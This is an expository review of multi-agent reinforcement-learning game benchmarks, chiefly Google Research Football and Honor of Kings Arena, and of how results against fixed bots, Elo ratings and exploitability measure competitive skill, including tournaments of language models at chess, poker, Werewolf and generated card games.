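An early version of the action set included a command to switch the active player while defending. Policies learned to switch away from a player so that the built-in bot, which could already defend, would control that player instead. Kurach and colleagues removed the command for this reason. Two later action sets brought back a similar problem by including an action that lets the bot decide what a player does. Song and colleagues advise against using both action sets, and point out that this action was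 available to TiKick, an agent presented as the first to tackle the eleven-a-side game with the whole team.

### The Academy and the multi-agent game

The 11 short practice scenarios make up the Football Academy. Besides the empty goal and the corner kick, they include a run at the goalkeeper with defenders chasing, attacks in which two or three players try to get around a defender by passing, and counterattacks by a full team.

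Researchers still use these scenarios more than the full match, and some of the scenarios involve only one learner. In *SLICR* (2026), the agent controls a single attacker who starts near midfield with five defenders behind. The paper also adds two harder versions, in which two or four of the defenders start between the attacker and the goal. *Generalized Intention Modeling* also uses a lone attacker, with two defenders moved in front. Other current work gives each attacker its own agent. For example, *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on one small attack and two counterattacks, with goals as the only reward.

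When learning agents control every player, the number of possible choices multiplies. A single player has 19 choices at each step, while ten players together have 19¹⁰, or about six trillion combinations. No program can compare that many, so it has to break the decision up, usually by letting each player choose separately.

Researchers also choose how much players observe, which changes the problem even when the scenario has the same name. Song and colleagues let players see nearly everything on the pitch. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent receives information about itself, nearby teammates, opponents and the ball, relative to its own position.

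The hardest change is in assigning credit, because all members of a team normally receive the same reward. If a midfielder passes to a striker who scores, both get a reward of 1, and so does a full-back who ran in circles during the attack. The algorithm then makes running in circles slightly more likely. It takes many matches, including some in which the full-back does something else, to establish that the circles contributed nothing.

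Lin and colleagues adjusted PPO with this in mind. The usual multi-agent version, MAPPO, applies PPO's limit on policy changes to each player separately, so small changes can combine into a large change in the team's behaviour. If each of ten players makes its chosen action 3% more likely, the combination becomes 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34 times as likely. Lin and colleagues put the limit on this product instead, so that the team's joint behaviour changes slowly. The new version matched or outperformed MAPPO in a kitchen game and some particle games.

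Song and colleagues tested seven algorithms in settings they standardised, with a built-in bot as goalkeeper. The table gives win rates in per cent for three of them. MAPPO lets players act separately but evaluates their moves using information about the whole pitch. MAT, the Multi-Agent Transformer, takes every player's observations as input and chooses all the actions centrally. QMIX estimates the value of each player's actions and combines the estimates.

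| Scenario | Learning players | MAPPO | MAT | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 2 | 92.9 | 96.6 | 95.6 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 2 | 66.0 | 81.1 | 58.1 |
| Three against one | 3 | 90.0 | 88.5 | 86.9 |
| Corner | 10 | 50.5 | 71.0 | 20.0 |
| Counterattack, easy | 10 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 57.5 |
| Counterattack, hard | 10 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 56.3 |
| Five-a-side match | 4 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Eleven-a-side match | 10 | 45.4 | 59.7 | 0.0 |

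Each figure is the highest average the algorithm reached at any point in training, so it somewhat overstates performance. The number of learners is also a poor guide to difficulty. Corners and counterattacks both have ten, but in a counterattack only four start near the action and what the others do matters little, while at a corner all ten can get in the way. MAT has the best results in the larger scenarios, but it is arguably a single agent controlling ten players.

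In the 2019 eleven-a-side match, one learner with bot teammates beat the hard bot by three goals. When ten learners played together, they won little more than half of their matches. The ten learners trained for fewer steps (100 million against 500 million) and the measures differ, so the results can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that the bot teammates in the original benchmark handled much of the task.

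### What later agents reached

In 2020 more than 1,000 teams entered a football competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The competition kept the default setup, in which each entry controlled the player with the ball or, when defending, the player nearest the ball, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The winner, WeKick, combined imitation with training against a league of opponents. TiKick then learned to control a whole team by training on recordings of WeKick.

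TiZero, built by Lin and colleagues, controlled all ten outfield players without learning from recordings. Because goals are scarce, the researchers began with easy situations, in which the players and the ball started close to the goal and the opponents were weak. The difficulty rose over ten levels as the agents improved. The agents then played against a growing collection of their own earlier versions.

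In the researchers' comparison, TiZero won 85.0% of its matches, with an average goal difference of 2.27. TiKick won 54.3%, WeKick 26.8% and the hard built-in bot 15.6%. In October 2022, TiZero also led a public ranking in which it played other people's agents, with a win rate of 95.8%.

Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether TiZero won through teamwork or through one skilled dribbler. It averaged 19.2 passes a match, against 7.0 for TiKick and 5.3 for WeKick, and 1.30 assists, against 0.61 and 0.20. The pass counts are weaker evidence of teamwork than they seem, because the training reward included 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal and a small penalty for players who bunched together, which partly rewarded the passing the researchers found. The hard bot also made 11.5 passes a match but lost most of its matches. The assists are more convincing, because an assist requires that the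 pass led to a goal.

Song and colleagues saw different behaviour in agents trained only on the two official rewards. In attack, one player dribbled through a weak point in the bot's defence while the others drew defenders away. In defence, the line moved forward together to catch attackers offside. The defending was coordinated, but the agents rarely passed, and the researchers thought the attacking play was tailored to a single opponent.

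### What a football score measures

Google Research Football is a good test of whether an algorithm can learn from rare rewards over thousands of steps. Researchers can make the task harder by removing the checkpoint bonuses and see how much performance falls. The environment also combines cooperation with competition, which Overcooked-AI does not. An attacking run that works in training can stop working when the defence changes, and all the players then have to adjust.

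Because researchers can place the ball and players anywhere, they can also look for weaknesses that ordinary matches seldom expose. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) divided the pitch into 160 cells and searched for starting positions from which TiZero did much worse than other trained policies. Although TiZero had a win rate of 85%, he found situations in which it made elementary mistakes, passing to an offside player or ignoring a better-placed teammate.

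But such a search finds only some of the weaknesses. For five-a-side matches, *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) reports that exploitability cannot be calculated exactly or even estimated. Nobody therefore knows how far the best football agent is from unbeatable. The researchers instead used Elo ratings and matches against unfamiliar policies.

Football agents are rarely tested with unfamiliar teammates. Lin and colleagues used one network for all ten players, with an input identifying which player each copy controlled. Each player's teammates are therefore copies of the same network, and they may share conventions that an unfamiliar teammate would not have learned, as self-play agents did in Overcooked-AI. The online ranking that Song and colleagues describe tests agents against opponents they did not train with, but each entry supplies its own team.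 A researcher could easily mix players from two teams, but the standard benchmarks do not include this test.

The benchmarks also have no standard set of human matches, so we can't tell from a goal difference of 3 against the bot whether the agent would beat a decent human player. Anyone can play with a keyboard or gamepad, but the game accepts only one action every 100 milliseconds, which Kurach and colleagues warn can feel like lag.

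The environment also does not test how well an agent adapts to new rules. The agent is not given the rules, but it has hundreds of millions of training steps to learn them, and they stay the same in the test. To study adaptation, a researcher would have to change the game after training.

Google Research Football is less clearly a test of handling physics, since the engine carries out the kicks and the agent normally receives exact positions. In *R2D-RL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it an important milestone but adapt an older simulator, RoboCup 2D, in which players receive noisy information and can issue lower-level commands to their bodies. After 30 million steps of training there, MAPPO lost eleven-a-side matches by an average of 12.83 goals. The opponent was a well-developed rule-based team and the training was short, so this does not prove that RoboCup is the harder game. The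 result leaves open how much football skill agents would show without Google Research Football's ready-made passes.

### Is it still maintained?

Google Research Football is barely maintained. piwheels' *gfootball* page dates the latest release, version 2.10.2, to 25 January 2022, and PyPI's *gfootball* page still listed it as the latest in October 2026. The ready-made Windows files support Python only up to version 3.10. Ecosyste.ms records a change to the code on 17 June 2025, the only one in a year, and an automated check that August gave the project 0 for maintenance. Google has not archived the repository, and in its one-line description still invites visitors to try "the new game server", which Kurach and colleagues replaced with the Kaggle competition in October 2020.

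The original training examples need TensorFlow 1.15, a long-outdated version of the machine-learning framework, and the trained agents that Kurach and colleagues published may not run with any other version. The easiest way to rerun the 2019 baselines is therefore to use the container they supply, which includes the old software. For new work, there are two alternatives from outside Google. The community version on the Farama Foundation's list works with current interfaces, and EnvPool's version covers the full matches and all 11 Academy scenarios. EnvPool's version cannot draw the game on screen, so researchers who want to watch the agents will need the original or the community version.

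## Honor of Kings Arena: changing the character and the opponent

Agents in Google Research Football use the same 19 actions whichever player they control, but in Honor of Kings the same buttons do different things for different heroes. Wei and colleagues built their environment around this difference. They argue that a competitive test should vary both the character an agent controls and the opponent it faces, since people who play such games have to master several heroes.

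The Honor of Kings Arena paper compares its environment with MetaWorld and RLBench, two collections of tasks in which a simulated robot arm does things like open doors or fetch balls. The tasks vary but the arm doesn't, so success is weak evidence that the same training would work for a robot with legs. Giving an agent new opponents while it keeps the same hero is like giving the arm new tasks, whereas giving it a new hero is more like giving the robot a new body.

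The 400 tasks form a grid, with a row for each target hero and a column for each opponent hero. A researcher can therefore change one hero and keep the other fixed. In the 20 tasks on the diagonal, both sides control the same hero.

### Playing a match

Each hero starts at its own base and earns gold and experience by destroying soldiers, turrets or the enemy hero. Gold buys equipment, and experience improves skills. The heroes belong to six broad types, including tanks, which survive heavy attacks, and assassins, which do great damage but die easily. In most of their experiments, Wei and colleagues fixed the order in which both sides bought equipment and upgraded skills, so that the agents only had to learn tactics.

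An action has three parts: a button, a direction and a target. *Hokoff* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with 12 buttons for its collection of recorded matches. Movement and skills each have a 16 × 16 grid of directions, and there are eight possible targets. Treating every combination as a separate action would give 12 × 16⁴ × 8, or about 6.3 million actions. The agent's network instead chooses each part separately, and a mask removes the parts that don't apply to the chosen button. Moving, for example, needs no target or skill direction, which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 choices.

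Another mask, the legal-action mask, rules out choices that the game doesn't currently allow, such as a skill that is still recharging. Suppose a policy gives a skill a probability of 0.4, moving 0.4 and a normal attack 0.2. If the skill is recharging, the mask sets its probability to zero and scales up the others to 0.67 and 0.33. When Wei and colleagues trained an agent without this mask, it quickly settled on a poor strategy and stopped improving. The mask includes some knowledge from experienced players, and researchers can write their own masks, so a higher score may come from a better mask.

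The rewards fall into five groups: collecting gold and experience, kills and deaths, damage, attacks on turrets and the crystal, and winning or losing. The suggested weights include 10 for turret health, 2 for the hero's own health, −1 for dying and −0.6 for killing the enemy hero. Qu and colleagues explain that the program subtracts the opponent's reward from the player's own, so a kill is worth −0.6 − (−1) = 0.4, before counting the gold and experience it brings. The subtraction also keeps the training reward zero-sum, unlike the checkpoint reward in Google Research Football.

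### Enemies the agent should not see

Heroes can see only part of the map, but the state the engine supplies includes enemies outside their view. Wei and colleagues say researchers should mask this information when the agent plays. Otherwise the agent would have information about every ambush in advance, and its win rate would not measure how well it handles partial observability. The agent would also have an unfair advantage over one that followed the normal rules.

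During training, PPO can still use hidden information, such as the positions of unseen enemies, to estimate how well the match is going, because the agent doesn't need that estimate afterward. In their own data, Qu and colleagues replace the details of unseen units with default values.

An agent without this information has to remember where it last saw the enemy. Wei and colleagues found that agents did better with an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. They think memory also helped agents use several skills in the right order.

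### Two transfer experiments from 2022

Wei and colleagues used PPO to train an agent to control the hero Diaochan against the built-in bot, which also controlled Diaochan. The agent won about 90% of these matches. They then tested the agent with other heroes without further training, playing 98 matches for each pairing.

In one experiment, the agent still played Diaochan while the bot played each of the other heroes in turn. In the other, the bot kept Diaochan and the agent played the other heroes. Win rates fell sharply in both experiments, and were zero when either the bot or the agent switched to Peiqinhu or Shangguanwaner.

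With 98 matches, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Small differences between heroes could therefore be due to chance, but a fall from 90% to zero is too large for chance to explain.

The results also depend on which hero the agent trained with. Wei and colleagues repeated the tests with agents trained with five different heroes, each against a bot with the same hero. Agents trained with Luna or Buzhihuowu coped better with new opponents, and the Buzhihuowu agent was the best at controlling other heroes. A training method could therefore seem to generalise better just because the researcher started with a different hero.

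### Training on five pairings

Wei and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train a single agent on five pairings instead of one. To prepare it for new opponents, they had it control Diaochan against Diaochan, Buzhihuowu, Luna, Ganjiangmoye and Zhongkui. To prepare it for new heroes, they had it control each of these five against Diaochan.

The other remedy was distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. Wei and colleagues trained five agents, one for each pairing, and used them as teachers for a single student. In the version they chose, the student plays the matches itself and learns how the teachers would act in the positions it reaches. It therefore practices recovering from its own mistakes, which it might not do if it learned only from the teachers' matches.

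The paper says that both remedies improved performance in all the test tasks. But it also says that the win rate stayed at zero in some pairings, such as those with Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner, so those pairings did not improve. The zeros also made it hard to compare the techniques. Elsewhere the paper claims improvement only on "many tasks", which fits the results better.

At the other extreme, both remedies won nearly every match when Buzhihuowu was the new opponent or the new hero. Buzhihuowu was one of the five heroes in the extra training, so these wins show that the agents had learned a pairing they practised. Only 15 of the 20 pairings in each test were new to them. Win rates near 100% also can't distinguish between two good methods, so Wei and colleagues released trained opponents of several strengths.

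Tencent had already combined these remedies on a larger scale for the full team game. According to Li and colleagues, its developers trained agents on fixed line-ups, distilled several of them into one, and then trained that agent with randomly picked heroes. The final system could play 40 heroes. This is good evidence that one network can learn to play many heroes, but it doesn't show whether the network could play an unfamiliar one, because by the end it had trained with all 40.

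### Does failure with a new hero show poor generalisation?

If a researcher kept Diaochan and secretly swapped two of her skill buttons but changed nothing else, the trained agent would use the wrong skills and probably lose. We wouldn't conclude that it had learned bad tactics, because it had no way of knowing about the swap in advance.

A new hero presents a similar problem. The agent receives the hero's identification number, and the state has extra entries for details specific to four heroes, including Diaochan and Luna. But an agent trained only with Diaochan has always seen the same number for its own hero, so it can't learn that a different number means a button heals instead of attacking. The legal-action mask shows when a skill is ready, but not what the skill does.

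Unlike a person, the agent in the 2022 experiment couldn't read a description of the new hero's skills or try them out before a serious match. Its failure shows that the policy doesn't transfer without further training, but we should expect this of almost any method that trains on a single hero. Even a success would be hard to interpret, since the new hero's buttons might happen to work much like Diaochan's.

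A better test would be to train the agent on, say, 15 heroes and evaluate it on the other five. Training on that many heroes would reward the agent for learning how a hero's description relates to its skills. Researchers could also let the agent practise with a new hero and count how many matches it needed to learn to play it.

The experiment with new opponents is fairer because Diaochan's buttons still do the same things. The agent can also see the enemy's health and position while the enemy is in view, and it could have learned general habits, such as retreating when it is weak. Losing to a new hero is therefore better evidence that the agent had learned to beat only one opponent.

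Some pairings may be harder than others. The game's developers wrote separate rules for how the bot controls each hero, so it may play some heroes better than others. Some heroes may also have a natural advantage over Diaochan. To account for this, researchers could train a reference agent on each test pairing, much as Carroll and colleagues trained one with the proxy human in Overcooked-AI. If the reference agent won 90% of its matches against Peiqinhu and the transferred agent won none, lack of practice would explain the gap. If both lost, the difficulty of the pairing would explain the losses. Wei and colleagues trained agents like this for the five pairings they distilled, but those pairings didn't include Peiqinhu or Shangguanwaner.

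### Hokoff: learning from recorded matches

Hokoff, a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, makes part of this comparison possible. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't play during training. Qu and colleagues recorded trained models of different strengths playing one-against-one matches and matches with three heroes on each side. Most of the datasets contain 1,000 matches.

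In the usual one-against-one recordings, both sides control the hero Luban. To test generalisation to new heroes, the researchers pick the agent's hero at random from a pool of five that includes Luban. To test generalisation to new opponents, they pick the opponent's hero from the same pool. In three-against-three play, each of the three roles has two possible heroes, which makes eight line-ups. Some datasets also include these random choices, so an agent can practise with the varied heroes before the test.

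The table gives the win rates, in per cent, of agents trained by behaviour cloning, the imitation method that Carroll and colleagues used for their human models. The "recorded model" is the model whose play the agent learned from.

| Mode | What varies in the test | Recorded model | Agent trained on usual heroes only | Agent trained on varied heroes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | Nothing | 50 | 33 | – |
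| One against one | Agent's hero | 23 | 6 | 8 |
| One against one | Opponent's hero | 77 | 58 | 59 |
| Three against three | Nothing | 50 | 48 | – |
| Three against three | Agent's heroes | 74 | 17 | 57 |
| Three against three | Opponents' heroes | 26 | 21 | 9 |

In one-against-one play, agents trained only with Luban won 58% of matches when the opponent's hero varied, compared with 33% when it stayed the same. The recorded model's win rate also rose, from 50% to 77%, so the other heroes were probably easier to beat, at least when these models controlled them. The agents' higher win rate therefore doesn't show that they were especially good at handling new opponents.

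The agent won 6% of its matches with varied heroes, and it may have won almost none with heroes other than Luban. If Luban came up in a fifth of the matches and the agent won 33% of those, wins with Luban alone would make up 6.6% of all matches. All five heroes are marksmen, a type that attacks from a distance, so even a similar role didn't help much. Lack of practice can't fully explain the low win rate, because practice with the varied heroes raised it only to 8%, and the recorded model itself won just 23%.

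The evidence is clearer in three-against-three play. The varied line-ups were stronger than the usual one, since the recorded model won 74% of its matches with them. Weak heroes therefore can't explain why the win rate of the agent that hadn't practised with these line-ups fell from 48% to 17%. The agent that had practised with them won 57% of its matches.

Training on varied opponents lowered agents' win rate in the three-against-three mode from 21% to 9%. This may be because the recorded model lost about three quarters of the training matches, so the agents had few examples of winning play to imitate.

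Hokoff also tests generalisation to opponents of a different strength. In one-against-one play, agents learned from recorded matches against one weaker and two stronger opponents, then played an opponent that wasn't in the recordings. Behaviour cloning won 19% of these matches, compared with 33% when the recordings included the test opponent. A method that Qu and colleagues designed for the game won about the same share in both cases, 32% and 31%. It treats each part of the action as a separate agent and uses QMIX, an algorithm that researchers had applied to whole football teams.

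The opponent accounts for much of the difficulty. In one exercise, Qu and colleagues removed the enemy hero, so the agent only had to destroy the turret and crystal quickly. Behaviour cloning, trained on expert recordings, scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is a random player's speed and 1 is the expert's.

### Small models and language models

*Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Honor of Kings' three-against-three mode, distilled to be small enough to run on a phone. It learned from two million decisions that a larger agent had made while playing itself. It chose actions 12.4 times faster than the larger agent and still won 40.32% of matches against it. The tests used eight fixed line-ups drawn from six heroes, so they measure how much skill survived the compression, but not how the agent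 would do in matches with other heroes.

Researchers have also trained language models on the game, but have not yet repeated the 2022 experiments with them. *Think in Games* (Liao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a written description of a moment in a real match and had them choose from 40 team-level actions, such as pushing a lane or defending the base. Training rewarded a model for matching what the human player had done. After training, Qwen-3-14B matched the players' labelled actions 90.91% of the time, up from 82.89%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 matched them 86.67% of the time without this training.

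These figures measure agreement with human players, not success in matches. Half of the recorded matches were losses, so a model could sometimes earn the reward by copying a mistake. The task also leaves out the controls, which make switching heroes hard for the Arena's agents. A language model only has to decide, for example, that the team should attack a turret, without working out which buttons to press.

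*What-If Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a language model to predict how the match will change after a possible action, and rewards it according to how well the prediction matches what happened. A model that could do this for an unfamiliar hero would have some of the information that the Diaochan agent lacked.

In *MOBA-VL*, Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a model to commentate on matches from video, then connected it to a separate program that produces game controls so that it could play live. The combined agent controlled one hero, Daji, against the game's bots. Another AI model scored the first 130 seconds of play on such things as movement and attack timing, giving the agent 45.50 out of 100, compared with 37.17 for the control program alone. The biggest improvement was in upgrading skills, from 40 to 66, while attack timing rose only from 30 to 35. The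 test doesn't show whether the agent could win a match or play any other hero.

### Who can use it

The training and evaluation code for Honor of Kings Arena is under the Apache 2.0 licence. The engine and replay tools are under Tencent's non-commercial licence, and users have to register before downloading them. Honor of Kings Arena is more open than some similar environments. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI published only an overview of its Dota 2 environment, and that Derk's Gym, another game of this type, requires a commercial licence.

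Hokoff's code is also under Apache 2.0. Researchers can train agents on its recordings without running the game, but they still need the game engine to measure win rates.

The encrypted engine also rules out some useful experiments. For example, a researcher testing how large a change an agent can tolerate might want to give Diaochan one new skill and keep everything else the same, but the smallest change Honor of Kings Arena allows is replacing her with a different hero.

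## What beating a fixed opponent shows about competitive skill

Researchers who use Google Research Football and Honor of Kings Arena mostly report how well an agent did against a built-in bot or other trained agents. OpenSpiel's main measure, exploitability, is how much the most damaging possible opponent would win against the agent. Agents can rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of measure. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program comes with a bot that always plays scissors, and a researcher tests three policies against it.

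| Policy | Average against the bot | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter paper, a quarter scissors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 |

The policy that scores best against the bot is the easiest to beat, and the unbeatable policy comes last.

Rock is the best reply to scissors, so the bot score accurately measures performance against that bot. How well it predicts performance against other opponents is disputed. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit one opponent's flaws but can be exploited themselves.

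### A, B and the built-in bot

Kurach and colleagues found an example in football. They trained a model, A, against the medium-strength bot in the full eleven-a-side game. They then stopped training A and trained a second model, B, against it. Finally, they played B against the medium-strength bot. They ran the experiment five times.

| Match | Average goal difference | Standard deviation over five runs |
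|---|---|---|
| A against the bot | 4.25 | 1.72 |
| B against A | 11.93 | 2.19 |
| B against the bot | −0.27 | 0.33 |

The results are intransitive because B beats A and A beats the bot, but B only roughly draws with the bot. B's average goal difference against the bot, −0.27 over five runs, is too close to zero to show that B was the weaker side. If skill were a single quantity and goal differences added up, B should have won by about 16 goals.

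A beat the bot comfortably, but that didn't make A hard to beat. Ordinary training produced an opponent that outscored A by about a goal every 25 seconds. B's failure is easier to explain, because B had never played the bot. Kurach and colleagues' interpretation is that B had practised against one team and learned what worked against that team.

The cycle may come from narrow training, and it doesn't show that football itself is circular like rock-paper-scissors. An agent trained against both A and the bot might have beaten both, but the experiment didn't include one.

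The strength of the bot can also change which training method looks better. With the checkpoint reward, PPO agents beat the easy bot by an average of 8.71 goals, and Ape-X DQN agents beat it by 7.06. Against the medium bot, PPO won by 1.11 and Ape-X DQN by 2.18. Against the hard bot, PPO lost by 0.75 and Ape-X DQN won by 1.20. PPO had trained for a tenth as many steps, so these results don't compare the algorithms fairly. But testing only against the easy bot would have favored the agents that did worse against the other two.

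### Searching for positions where TiZero fails

The football agent TiZero had a win rate of 85%. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the search for TiZero's weaknesses. Samvelyan also included this search in a thesis.

The program used 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the easy, medium and hard bots. For each policy, it kept an archive with 160 slots, one for each area of the pitch where the ball might start. It first filled some slots with random arrangements of the players. It then repeatedly picked a stored arrangement, shifted the players and the ball by small random amounts, and played out the next 128 steps, or about 13 seconds. If TiZero did worse from the new arrangement than from the one already stored for that area, the program replaced the old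 arrangement with the new one.

To measure how badly TiZero did, the program calculated its regret:

regret = *V*(reference, TiZero) − *V*(TiZero, TiZero).

Here *V* is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if nobody scores. If the reference policy scores against TiZero from some position, but neither team scores when TiZero plays its own copy from there, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. The maximum is 2, when the reference policy scores and TiZero concedes. The program averaged four attempts from each position because the simulator is random, and the regret at one position reached 1.75.

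This calculation is nearly the same as the one for exploitability, but Samvelyan and colleagues used the policies they had instead of a best response. Apart from sampling error, the regret is therefore a lower bound on what a team could gain from that position by playing a policy other than TiZero's.

A nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions the search produced, and scored within the 13 seconds in about 70%. But TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average from purely random positions, so its weaknesses were not easy to find.

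Besides passing badly, TiZero's players sometimes shot into their own goal when under no pressure, or shot from a narrow angle when a few steps towards the centre would have given them a better chance. They also sprinted all the time and tried to block opponents rather than tackle them. In one example, an opponent walked slowly past three defenders and scored.

The 70% figure doesn't estimate how often TiZero concedes in real matches, because the search looked for bad positions and an opponent can't choose to start from one. Each position was tried only four times, so some probably stayed in the archive partly by luck. The trouble with slow runners is more serious, because an opponent could run slowly in any match. This weakness didn't show in the 85% win rate, perhaps because none of the opponents in those matches played that way.

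A similar problem has appeared in Go, at a much higher level of play. Samvelyan and colleagues cite an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program, in which specially trained opponents won more than 97% of their games by causing it to make serious blunders, even though amateur players easily beat these opponents.

### Graded opponents and Elo ratings

A fixed opponent also stops being informative once agents beat it nearly every time. The built-in bot in Honor of Kings Arena plays at about the Gold level, the third of eight ranks for human players. Wei and colleagues treat Gold as an entry level. Their PPO agent overtook the bot within two hours of training but kept improving for about ten. A win rate against the bot would not show most of the later improvement.

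Honor of Kings Arena provides trained opponents at several levels. In one example, it tests an agent controlling Diaochan at different points in its training against several versions of an opponent controlling Buzhihuowu. Each version is useful while the agent wins some matches and loses others, and a stronger one can replace it once the agent wins routinely.

Opponents graded by strength may still lack variety. If they were all trained by the same method, they may share a weakness, and an agent could beat the opponents at every level by exploiting it.

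Wei and colleagues also used Elo ratings. In the usual version, an agent rated *R*₁ should score

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

on average against an agent rated *R*₂, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points predicts about 0.91.

The Elo formula assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If one agent beats the bot nine times in ten, and a second agent beats the first nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 in each pairing. Elo then predicts odds of 81 to 1 for the second agent against the bot, or a score of nearly 99%. In the football experiment, the corresponding match was close to even. No three ratings can fit such results, but the fitting procedure will still produce them, and a reader can't detect the poor fit from the ratings alone.

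The ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Suppose ten rock-paper-scissors players each meet all the others once. If eight always play scissors, one always plays rock and one always plays paper, the rock player wins eight of nine matches and gets the highest rating. If the eight scissors players always played rock instead, the paper player would come top. In Honor of Kings Arena, the ratings during training compare the bot and models saved at different times. A rising curve therefore mainly shows that later models beat earlier ones, and B would have looked just as good compared with A.

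Researchers can check for this by publishing the full table of results between pairs and comparing it with what the ratings predict.

### Language models at chess, poker and Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had language models play each other on a large scale, using models available in February 2026 that their developers had not trained specifically for the tournament. The models played chess, two-player poker (no-limit Texas hold'em) and Werewolf, in which eight players talk and vote while two hidden werewolves try to avoid discovery.

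In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour. The models had to work out for themselves which moves were legal, and lost if they failed four times in a row. Because the models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, the researchers repeated the tournament from 20 popular starting positions, and the ranking barely changed.

Poker needs far more games because luck matters so much. Each pair played 20,000 hands, and the ten models played 900,000 in all. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every deal twice, with seats and cards swapped. Suppose model X wins 30 chips with a pair of aces, and its opponent wins only 20 with the same aces. X comes out 10 chips ahead, and that difference has more to do with how the models played than with who got the aces.

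In the results table, a dash means the model did not take part. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a poker hand.

| Model | Chess, Elo | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands | Werewolf, place out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 5.5 | 2 |
| o3 | 1009 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 | 7 |
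| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 12.8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, so a good result in one game is weak evidence of general strategic skill.

The poker averages also depend on which models took part. Grok 4 came third in chips but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, when the average model would win four or five. It made much of its profit from weak opponents, and won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands, more than the 75 it would have lost by folding every hand. Its losses added about 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to the average score of the other nine models, so without GPT-5 mini, some of the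 modest profits in the table might have been losses.

Yet GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. It raised 98% of the time when it could open the betting, and Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind to such raises 44% of the time. The reckless raising probably worked because Gemini 3 Pro folded too readily. A model's average over all opponents would not show this.

The Werewolf results are more encouraging for people who rely on ratings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for cycles by checking which model in each pair won more often against the other. They found none in the full set of 31,472 games, but about two per sample in random samples of 1,000 games. Small tournaments can therefore produce cycles by chance, although chance can't explain a gap as large as the one in the football experiment.

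The difference may come from what the competitors were trained to do. B trained only to beat A, and the KataGo attackers trained to beat KataGo, but nobody had trained GPT-5.2 to beat Gemini 3 Pro at Werewolf. A tournament between separately developed agents shows how they do against each other, but not how one of them would do against an opponent developed to beat it.

### Fresh games with known solutions

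*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player betting games with hidden cards, because language models may have been trained on a great deal of text about chess and poker. The program varies the deck, the order of betting, and extra rules such as auctions or chances to peek at a card. The researchers chose 50 varied games from 2,000 that passed automatic checks, and twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. Each pair of models played every deal from both seats.

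GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, 0.72 chips a game above the average model, but its lead over the next three was within the margin of error. The lowest-rated model, Llama 3.3 70B, was 2.56 chips below average. The higher-rated model came out ahead in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. The researchers also predicted the models' strengths in ten new games before anyone had played them, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. So in this case, results against one group of opponents carried over to other games, at least with much the same players.

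Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of the 50 games so they could compare the models with perfect play. Ten models played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium policy. The five frontier models nearly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88.

They then scored each decision by how many chips the model gave up compared with the best available action, assuming equilibrium play from then on. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues had proposed a similar method for OpenSpiel games. GPT-6 Astra gave up no chips in 99.1% of its decisions.

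But a player can break even with an equilibrium policy and still be easy to beat. "Always rock" breaks even against the equal mix, and each of its decisions would count as perfect under this scoring. Its weakness shows only against an opponent who notices the pattern and plays paper.

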